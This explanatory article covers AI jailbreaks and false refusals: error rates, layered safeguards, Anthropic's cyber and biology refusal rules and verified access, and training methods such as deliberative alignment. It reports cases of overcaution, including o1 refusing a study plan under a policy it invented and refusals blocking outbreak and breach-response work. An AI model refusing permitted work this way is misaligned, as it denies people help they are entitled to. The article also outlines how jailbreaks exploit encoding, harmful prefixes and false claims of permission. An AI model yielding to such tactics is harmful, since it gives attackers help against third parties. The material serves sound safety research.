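# Preventing AI jailbreaks and keeping refusals accurate

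## What jailbreaks and false refusals are

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to provide help its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for making a weapon or code for breaking into a company's network. A false refusal, also called an over-refusal or a false positive, occurs when the system refuses a harmless request. The companies that run chat models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), try to prevent both. This is difficult because the simplest way to stop more harmful requests is to refuse more requests of every kind, which causes more false refusals.

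### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model starts as a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to predict the next words in a very large body of text. That text includes chemistry textbooks and hacking tutorials, and at this stage the model doesn't consistently refuse any kind of request. The developer then has people, or other AI systems following written instructions, grade the model's answers, and trains it to make highly graded answers more likely. If the graders prefer a refusal to a working recipe for poison, the model learns to refuse requests for poison. In *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, published in Communications of the ACM, the Cisco researcher Aman Priyanshu describes the method as telling a model what not to output and then training it to refuse.

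Training gives the model a tendency to refuse certain requests, rather than a rule to look up. The model generalizes from its training examples to new requests, and it can err in either direction. An oddly phrased dangerous request may resemble nothing the model learned to decline, while a harmless one may share words with dangerous ones. Communications of the ACM gives the example of mustard and mustard gas, which a safeguard has to tell apart, and says nuclear physics students could be blocked because of their search terms.

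Many refusals come from outside the model. A separate program may read the conversation and stop it, which looks much the same to the user. Some systems then pass the request to a weaker model instead of just refusing. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology question is blocked, the less capable Claude Opus 5 answers it instead. The company calls this a fallback.

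### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". This definition leaves out some related problems. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone can download them and retrain the model until it stops refusing, without any clever prompting. A person can also get harmful help by asking a plain question that the safeguards miss. Tricking a model into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives from the developer, is a jailbreak only in a loose sense. Anthropic does not try to prevent this, and publishes those instructions itself.

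Jailbreaks differ most in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts cybersecurity jailbreaks into minor, narrow harmful and universal. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are very unlikely to do harm but that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific dangerous thing. A universal jailbreak uses a single technique to unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying software flaws that weaker models could also find, a finding that led to the model's suspension for part of June 2026. Anthropic classed it as a minor jailbreak.

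A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. An attacker who has only a narrow jailbreak must find a new one for each step, whereas a universal jailbreak keeps working. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate harmful information, as opposed to a single toxic output. Xander Davies leads jailbreak testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that probes models for weaknesses.

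AISI and Anthropic use the word "universal" differently. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* applies it to techniques that override safeguards "across a range of harmful request categories", while Anthropic applies it to a technique that opens a wide range of tasks within one field, such as hacking. A method that unlocked most cybersecurity tasks and nothing in biology would be universal in Anthropic's sense but might not be in AISI's.

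AISI found universal jailbreaks, as it defines them, in every system it tested, but some models now take much more effort to break. Davies reports that his team broke one model in about 10 minutes using an attack that was already public, and needed more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It adds that someone will probably find one eventually.

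### Four outcomes and two error rates

A request is either harmful or harmless, and the system either refuses it or answers it. That gives four outcomes, two of them errors.

| | The system refuses | The system answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** (how to make mustard gas) | Correct refusal | Missed harm (false negative) |
| **Harmless request** (how to make mustard) | False refusal (false positive) | Correct answer |

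Refusal accuracy is how reliably a system refuses the requests it should refuse and answers the ones it should answer. A successful jailbreak gets the system to answer a request it should refuse.

Requests don't always fit neatly into the table's rows. Much knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, so the right row for a question can depend on who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the premise that a system given only the question will refuse some legitimate users and serve some malicious ones. Any count of errors therefore depends on someone's earlier decision about which requests are harmful.

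Once someone has made that decision, each error has a rate.

*Attack success rate = jailbreak attempts that obtain the harmful help ÷ all jailbreak attempts*

*False refusal rate = harmless requests that the system refuses ÷ all harmless requests*

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal story, gives an example of the first. Researchers at the networking company Cisco tested 15 models from five developers, steering conversations step by step around the models' restrictions. Their attacks succeeded 8% of the time on the most resistant model and 88% of the time on the least. Even an 8% success rate offers limited protection, since an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of working, someone who made twenty attempts would succeed at least once about 81% of the time.

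The false refusal rate is calculated the same way, using the table's row for harmless requests. If a tester sends a system 2,000 ordinary biology questions and it refuses 60 of them, the rate is 3%. Even a low rate can affect many people, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful and that the system refuses 1% of the rest. It will then refuse about 10,000 harmless requests and at most 100 harmful ones, so nearly all of its refusals will be mistaken.

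The attack success rate and the false refusal rate need to be read together, because a model can get a perfect score on the first by refusing everything or on the second by answering everything. A model that refused 70% of requests at random would let through 30% of attacks and refuse 70% of harmless requests. The two rates add up to 100% for any model that cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones, however often it refuses, so only a sum well below 100% is evidence that a model can tell them apart.

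In June 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that reduced jailbreaks but increased false refusals. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In August the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research questions. If so, the system got better at telling requests apart and didn't just become more lenient. The 85% drop covers all biology fallbacks, including correct ones, so it doesn't show how many harmless questions the system still diverts.

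### Who bears each error

When a system answers a harmful request, it usually harms people who had no part in the conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used Claude to speed up break-ins and data theft. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company for a ransom.

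A false refusal harms the person asking and anyone who depends on that person's work. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people catch mainly from rodents. Biology safeguards are supposed to protect this kind of public health work. The problem extends beyond one company. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a subscriber who uses its models for genomics, teaching and laboratory planning complains of blocked requests and says they reported essentially the same fault a year earlier.

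The harms of false refusals and misuse are hard to weigh against each other. False refusals are frequent but mostly do little harm, and users complain about them quickly. Serious misuse is rarer and may come to light months later, if at all, but a single case can do great harm. Anthropic said it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, though it expected the block to frustrate legitimate users.

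### The layers of defence

No single safeguard catches everything, so developers stack several, a strategy known as defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers adopting it across training, release and later monitoring. There are four main layers:

- Training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests.
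- Safety classifiers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, are separate and usually smaller AI systems that read a conversation as it happens and decide whether to block it.
- Access rules determine who may use which capabilities, so that people whose work the company has checked can get help that others cannot.
- Monitoring of accounts looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations, after which the company can ban the user or repair the gap.

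The last two layers use knowledge of the person, which the first two mostly lack. Under its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic lets security professionals who pass a check do advanced work with fewer interruptions, and since October 2026 it has offered them three levels of access. Monitoring can reveal things that are not visible in a single exchange. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes a request for help with a grant proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible, research that could serve vaccine development or do great harm. Anthropic blocked the request and later discovered that the researchers were reaching Claude through an outside platform that evaded the company's regional restrictions and automatically passed rejected prompts to another AI model.

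Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces a common picture of layered defenses, a stack of Swiss cheese slices in which each slice has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The amount of protection depends on whether the layers fail separately. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but the second layer adds little if the same disguise fools both.

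### Three questions

Even with all four layers in place, developers have to keep working on their defences. Davies has watched attackers devise more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress, and considers the field "a long way from cracking it". His team's data also suggest that greater capability alone does not make models much harder to jailbreak. The gains have come from deliberate investment, which a company has to keep up as its models, users and attackers change.

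How to measure a jailbreak's success is also unsettled. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. The industry had no agreed severity scale for settling such disputes. Social media posts can make every model look easy to break, while company documents make the same models look robust. Both may be accurate because they concern different requests. For example, Davies needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics.

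His team took between 30 minutes and five hours to break the latest models from different companies, so some developers evidently know more about defending their models than others do, or spend more on it. Defences that work are hard to share, though, because each is fitted to one company's model, customers and rules about what to refuse, and a description detailed enough for a competitor to copy may also help an attacker get around it.

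## Deciding which requests to refuse

A developer has to write down which requests its system should refuse before anyone can count the system's mistakes. The developer can therefore change the system's measured accuracy by rewriting those rules, without improving its safeguards.

The rules are hardest to write in fields where the same knowledge is useful for both attack and defence. Anthropic has published how it decides which requests to refuse in two such fields, cybersecurity and biology, and its approach differs between them.

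### Four categories of cybersecurity request

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after its suspension in June 2026, it published a four-category list of the cybersecurity tasks that the model's classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited use** | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays; sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
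| **High-risk dual use** | Penetration testing, which means breaking into a system to find its weaknesses; writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| **Low-risk dual use** | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
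| **Benign use** | Debugging; studying logs for signs of a break-in | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits tasks that help attackers far more than they help defenders. These include creating ransomware, but also some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading antivirus software, because these can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

High-risk dual-use work is routine in the security profession. A bank may hire a firm to break into its network, and the firm's staff will guess passwords and move from machine to machine much as a thief would. Because the job is to imitate a crime, no one can tell from the task alone whether it is legitimate.

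Low-risk tasks tend to help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic still blocks many of them as part of its safety margin, the probably harmless requests it refuses to catch more of the harmful ones. Benign tasks offer little or no opportunity for abuse, so blocking one is a false positive.

A small change in a task can move it from one end of the list to the other. Taking malware apart to learn how it works is benign, while debugging malware is prohibited. An email that tricks someone into installing malware is also prohibited, but one that tricks them into sending money is outside the list, because Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no hacking. If the classifiers allowed the second email, a tester who counted that as a failure would be applying a rule that Anthropic didn't set for them.

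### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic treats finding a software flaw more leniently than writing an exploit for it. A defender who learns of a flaw can fix it, which protects everyone who installs the fix. Security professionals have long held that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, and the US government has taken the same position.

Attackers also read published disclosures of flaws, and they can sometimes work out an exploit from the description or even from the repair. Anthropic blocks automatic exploit writing so that an attacker who knows about a flaw still has to write the exploit without the model's help.

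Anthropic's original rules for Fable 5 made an exception for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. The classifiers were supposed to block any search for them. Blocking Fable 5 may keep such a flaw from attackers, but if many models can find the flaw, a block keeps the information from defenders while attackers get it elsewhere.

This exception is difficult to apply. A request to check a program for flaws reads the same whether the program contains a simple mistake or one that only a leading expert would notice, so a safeguard may be unable to distinguish the two cases until the model has found a flaw. The rule also depends on other companies' products, because a search that counts as high-risk today becomes low-risk once a competitor releases a model that can do it.

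In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the new version of the model could now search for vulnerabilities but still could not develop exploits. Fable 5.1 also passes requests for penetration testing to weaker models, along with requests to find flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software is sold. Anthropic probably restricts work on compiled programs because people who maintain a program have its source code, while an outsider often has only the compiled version.

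Suppose a user asks Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to search some source code, and each finds a serious flaw that no other public model could have found. Fable 5's answer is a missed harm under the original rules, but Fable 5.1's is correct under the newer ones.

Anthropic says its newest cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because they now allow searches for vulnerabilities. The figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from this rule change and how much came from classifiers that distinguish requests better. In the same announcement, Anthropic also reports a drop of about 60% in all cyber interventions per coding session, a count that includes correct blocks.

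### Why biology is harder to divide

Cybersecurity has a usable distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Biology often has no equivalent, because a researcher may need to produce a dangerous substance to develop a treatment. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Similarly, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

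A question about growing a virus or purifying a toxin could come from a vaccine project or a weapons project, and the two may share many steps. Anthropic says sophisticated actors know how to exploit this ambiguity by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Anthropic found in its own assessments that Fable 5 could give these actors capabilities they could not get elsewhere.

Anthropic responded by separating everyday questions from professional research. Since August 2026 Fable 5 has answered far more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, but it still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. This distinction is easier to apply than one based on the user's purpose. However, it excludes the people who could do the most with the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and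 drug development".

Molecular design shows how much those researchers may be losing. Many drugs work by attaching to a target in the body, so developing one often starts with designing a molecule that attaches strongly. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, design such molecules for 12 targets. Outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field.

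The restriction applies even to scientists Anthropic is trying to attract. In late August 2026, Anthropic offered researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions 10,000 free or discounted places on its subscription plans, after checking the head of each laboratory. Those working in biology and chemistry could use only Opus-class models for that work.

### Who is asking, and with what permission

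A hired tester and an intruder can type the same request. They differ in who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed to the test, and the conversation may not include either fact.

If a model asks whether a user has permission, the user can easily lie. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, reported that in attackers' prompt logs, an unverified claim of ownership or permission was often enough to make a model comply.

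A refusal rule will block honest testers if it disregards users' claims to be testers, and it will let attackers through if it accepts those claims, however well the system interprets the request.

Statements of bad intent are more useful than statements of good intent, since people rarely have a reason to invent them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide to its access scheme for security professionals, bars any request with stated malicious intent, even from users who have passed its checks. Applicants who state a good intention have to support it with evidence from outside the conversation.

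### Refusal and fallback

Once a company determines that a request isn't allowed, it still has to decide what the user gets. The simplest response is a refusal, which gives an attacker nothing and doesn't require a second model that is safe to use instead. For something like ransomware, refusing has little downside because almost no legitimate user loses out.

Refusals do more damage when the system has misjudged the request. Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the harm to defenders when safeguards block legitimate security work. During a breach in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the main cloud-based model it used refused to analyse forensic data. Responding to a breach is benign under Anthropic's four categories, so by that standard the refusal was a mistake, and it came when a delay could do the most harm. Instead of refusing, a model can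 give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details, called a safe completion.

Fallback gives the user a complete answer from a less capable model. This works well for a student with a basic question, which the weaker model can probably answer just as well. It helps a researcher much less if they chose the stronger model because the weaker one couldn't do the job. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that when Fable 5 launched, AI researchers reacted angrily to learning that it would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an earlier model.

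Falling back to a weaker model is safe only if that model lacks the dangerous ability, which may vary by subject. During Anthropic's benchmark tests of Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 took over most blocked cybersecurity tasks, while the newer Opus 5 took over biology tasks. The weaker models also improve with each release and eventually need their own restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Opus 5.5, a later model in the series, has safeguards that block most cyber work. A request that falls back to such a model may be blocked again.

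Fallback also makes broad blocking easier for a company to justify, because a user whose request is mistakenly blocked still gets an answer from another model. Anthropic could release Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, in part because Opus 5 could answer them. The company says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

### Wider access for verified professionals

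Verified access adjusts safeguards according to who is asking. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the public as Fable, with strict safeguards, and to vetted users as Mythos, with looser ones. People qualify through the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program, depending on their field.

The cyber programme has three tiers, which Anthropic describes as follows.

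| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense** | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| **Red Team** | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| **Specialized** | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

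Higher tiers require more evidence from applicants. An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government ID and describe their security work. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must also document the company's security programme, name the team's leader and show evidence of the team's skill. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier.

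These checks are better at establishing who a user is than whether they have permission to test a particular system. A red team has to confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance, but Anthropic is unlikely to be able to check every approval. Still, a named company risks more by lying about approval than an anonymous user does. Anthropic also normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

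Approved accounts attract thieves because a stolen one unlocks more than an ordinary account does. Anthropic requires stronger login security, background checks and organisation-controlled devices for the upper two tiers. Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion and attacks that knock a service offline.

The main argument for verified access is that it lets a company keep strict rules for the public without denying its best tools to defenders. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Project Glasswing, an earlier programme that gave Mythos to organisations securing critical software. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. That number comes from Anthropic's survey of some partners and doesn't show how many of the flaws the same teams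 would have found with a public model.

The programme also suggests that the public safeguards don't fully match Anthropic's written categories. Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis, but Anthropic's list for Fable 5 classed incident response and reverse engineering malware as benign. If the public models reliably allowed benign work, security teams would have less need for the lowest tier.

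The programme still excludes many legitimate users. People on Claude's free plan can't apply at all. An independent penetration tester, however skilled, can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Security companies also can't yet use the programme to build products in which customers prompt the model themselves. Access has also depended on location, since only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it in September 2026.

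Access for biologists came later, through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. By late August 2026 it had enrolled only its first participants. Approved scientists get safeguards suited to professional research, but restrictions in other fields still apply, so a verified virologist gets no extra help with hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now lists the newer model of that name as available to vetted organisations through both programmes. OpenAI restricts some biology work under a policy called Trusted Access, which the genomics subscriber on its user forum blamed for blocked requests.

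### One company's line among many

Anthropic published its cybersecurity categories partly to start a discussion with other companies, governments and researchers about where to draw such lines. For now, users can often try another model when one refuses. Cisco Talos watched one attacker switch from a model with safeguards to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

Blocking help that is already easy to find is harder to justify, because it mostly affects people who follow the rules. The case for blocking abilities that only the strongest models have is much stronger, but only until a model with weaker safeguards has them too.

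## Training a model to refuse accurately

Much of the work of teaching a model which requests to refuse happens in post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training also causes many false refusals.

### From example answers to reinforcement learning

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes the common post-training methods, which developers usually combine.

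Training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The developer might pair a bomb-making question with a refusal, and a question about how fireworks get their colours with a full explanation. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make each token (a word or part of a word) in the example answers more probable.

Developers can't write an example for every situation, so they next collect preferences. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer. Developers usually use these choices to train a separate reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a new answer. An AI system can also rate answers using written principles, which makes it easier to collect many ratings, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI.

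In reinforcement learning, the model answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model now learns from its own answers, including its mistakes, instead of copying answers from someone else.

The developer has to balance examples of refusing against examples of helping. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the balance as a formula:

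*Total loss = α × loss on harmful requests + (1 − α) × loss on harmless requests*

The loss measures how far the model is from giving the answers the developer wants. When α is 1, the model trains only on harmful requests paired with refusals. Lowering α gives more weight to harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

### How a model learns the wrong cues

A training example shows the model that it should refuse a request, but not which part of the request is the problem. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is objectionable, but the request also contains a polite appeal for help and the harmless idea of making a video. A model that learns to refuse this request may also associate refusal with the harmless parts, which the researchers call refusal triggers.

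Preference ratings and reinforcement learning can reinforce the same shortcut. If the word "kill" appears only in violent requests during training, a model that refuses whenever it sees the word earns as high a reward as one that interprets the request correctly. The first model may then refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program. The safety report published with OpenAI's o1 model, called a system card, gives this as an example of the questions used to check for false refusals (OpenAI, 2024). A model that relies on the shortcut may also answer a harmful request that avoids the familiar words.

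Xue and colleagues took a version of Meta's Llama 3 whose refusals another developer had removed, and trained it to refuse again. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving the documents legally. Before training, the model refused fewer than 4% of the rewritten requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of the rewritten ones. When they gave ordinary harmless requests 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%.

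Ordinary harmless examples helped so little because they didn't resemble the harmful ones. A model can learn to answer questions about cooking and still refuse anything about filing cabinets. The researchers therefore tried pairing the rewritten requests with helpful answers and using those as the harmless examples. They needed only 248, compared with about 22,000 generic ones.

| Result on Llama 3 | Before training | Trained with generic harmless examples | Trained with matched harmless examples |
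|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General user requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Matched examples prevented most of the false refusals, but the model complied with more of the harmful requests. It also refused general requests about four times as often as before training. Reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward produced a similar pattern. On one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, generic examples raised the refusal rate from 10% to 67%, while matched examples raised it to 18%.

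The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so these figures don't show how useful or dangerous the remaining answers were. The size of the trade-off also depends on how a developer trains and tests the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, cautions against assuming that a safer model must be less useful.

### Why disguised requests get through

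*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for jailbreaks that researchers still use. One, called competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can bring these goals into conflict. For example, obeying a harmless-looking instruction about how to write the answer may make a refusal an unnatural way to continue. When the researchers replaced the instruction in one such attack with a neutral one, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers, which suggests that the conflict caused the failure.

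The other explanation is mismatched generalization, which means that safety training covers fewer situations than the rest of a model's training. For instance, a model trained on much of the internet may be able to interpret encoded text without having been trained on any examples of refusing encoded requests. It then answers such a request as it would any other instruction.

Wei and colleagues designed attacks around both ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the strongest models of early 2023. The attacks succeeded on all 32 harmful requests drawn from the companies' own red teaming. Both companies have long since replaced those models, but the underlying problem remains. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) draws much the same conclusion about newer attacks, that a model needs to recognise a risk in unfamiliar wording as well as know the policy.

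Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not fix either weakness, because competing objectives result from what training rewards, and a more capable model can understand requests disguised in more ways. They concluded that safety training has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects. The UK AI Security Institute later found that capability alone does little to make models harder to jailbreak, which is consistent with their argument.

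One way to teach a model to refuse disguised harmful requests is to train it on examples of them. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes pairing 100 harmful requests with disguised versions and training the model to refuse the disguised version as it does the plain one. The test used 100 other requests in the same format, so it can show whether the training carries over to new harmful topics, but not whether it carries over to new kinds of disguise.

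More training on disguised harmful requests can also increase false refusals if the disguises resemble ordinary requests. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted the internal activity of a Llama model as it processed seven families of jailbreak and several sets of harmless requests. The activity for some of the jailbreaks overlapped with the activity for the harmless requests. Their defence adjusts the model's internal processing while it writes an answer, without retraining it.

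### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Trained refusals tend to begin with the same few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Meta's Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to a set of harmful instructions. They argued that safety training changes little in a model's behaviour beyond these opening words, a problem they call shallow safety alignment.

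The evidence comes from comparing safety-trained models with the base models they were built from. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers made it start each response with an apology and the beginning of a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%, although it had received no safety training. Conversely, when they made safety-trained models start with part of a harmful answer, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

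They also measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each point in a harmful answer, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*KL divergence = sum over all possible next tokens of P(token) × log [P(token) ÷ Q(token)]*

Here P is the probability that the safety-trained model gives a token, and Q is the probability that the base model gives it. The divergence is zero when the models make identical predictions. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer had started, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

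Ordinary training gives a model few chances to learn to stop after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't start with half of a harmful answer, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer during reinforcement learning.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) adds a mathematical explanation. Language models tend to continue a text in the way it has begun. Even a base model can finish a refusal after seeing the first few words, so it learns very little from training on the rest. If the base model already gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions, which governs how much a training step can change them, is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. This limit shrinks toward zero as the model approaches certainty, so learning nearly stops.

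Real models are less certain than the theorem assumes. Lyu and colleagues treat probabilities of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language, and at that level the limit is weak. Still, in the two Llama models they measured, the probability rose sharply after the opening words, which supports the general idea.

They also found that a stronger opening is not enough, because a short piece of harmful text inserted into a refusal could turn the model towards a harmful answer, even after it had been refusing for many words. They recommend training models to return to a refusal from any point in an answer.

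Several newer methods try to make the effects of training last longer:

- Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often improved resistance to common attacks.
- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages. Across three models, this suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
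- *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies, so that training mainly changes the assessment. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the safety of the reply changed with it, so the decision itself still needs protection.

Qi and colleagues studied models that are now old, but in October 2026 *ShallowDefend* still described safety training in current models as shallow. However, *EvalSafetyGap* points out that the evidence comes from selected models and settings and does not establish that post-training changes only a model's style.

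### Reasoning over a written policy

A model that learns from examples and ratings has to work out the developer's rules for itself. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly. The company used it for its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The training works as follows:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
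2. It gives the model safety-related requests along with the relevant parts of its written policy, and the model reasons about the policy before answering.
3. A reward model with access to the policy filters out poor answers.
4. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, reasoning and answers that remain. The model has to learn to recall the policy, because the prompt no longer contains it.
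5. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new answers against the policy, which trains the model to reason about it more effectively.

Constitutional AI also starts from written principles, but according to OpenAI it uses them only to produce ratings, so the trained model never learns the text. A model that has learned the policy and reasons before answering can avoid both errors that surface cues cause. It can infer that an encoded message contains a harmful request, or that the process someone wants to kill is a computer program.

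OpenAI compared o1, which had this training, with the earlier GPT-4o. The share of safe responses to a set of difficult harmful requests rose from 71.3% to 92%. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share answered rose from 92.4% to 94%. The share answered rose much more for harmless requests that combined text with images, from 48% to 96%, while the share of safe responses to harmful requests of that kind fell slightly, from 99% to 96%.

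These figures don't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 was also better at reasoning in general. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Deliberative Alignment* points out that attackers had essentially designed the jailbreaks in these tests for models without this training, and that new ones could target the reasoning itself.

Reasoning can also lead to new kinds of false refusal. OpenAI ran an automated monitor over about 102,000 responses from o1-preview, an early version of o1, and flagged 91 in which the model withheld information because of a policy it had made up. In one example, o1 refused to write a study plan for a user's university application because it reasoned that doing so would be academic cheating.

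Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested the approach on small open models. Seven reasoning models, the teachers, wrote reasoning about policy, and six other models, the students, learned from it. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but didn't reliably produce safer students. Training on one weak teacher's reasoning also cut a student's scores on general tests by about half.

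The students' unsafe answers resembled what their base models would have produced, which suggests that old behaviour had survived the training. But for many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe answer, the students answered safely in more than half of eight attempts. The researchers reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three tests by generating eight answers and choosing the one least like the base model's. OpenAI's models are far larger and can learn from their own reasoning, so they may not share all of these problems.

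Later work has combined reasoning with efforts to deepen safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that changes a model's predictions throughout its reasoning and final answer on safety-related requests, but barely changes them on general ones.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

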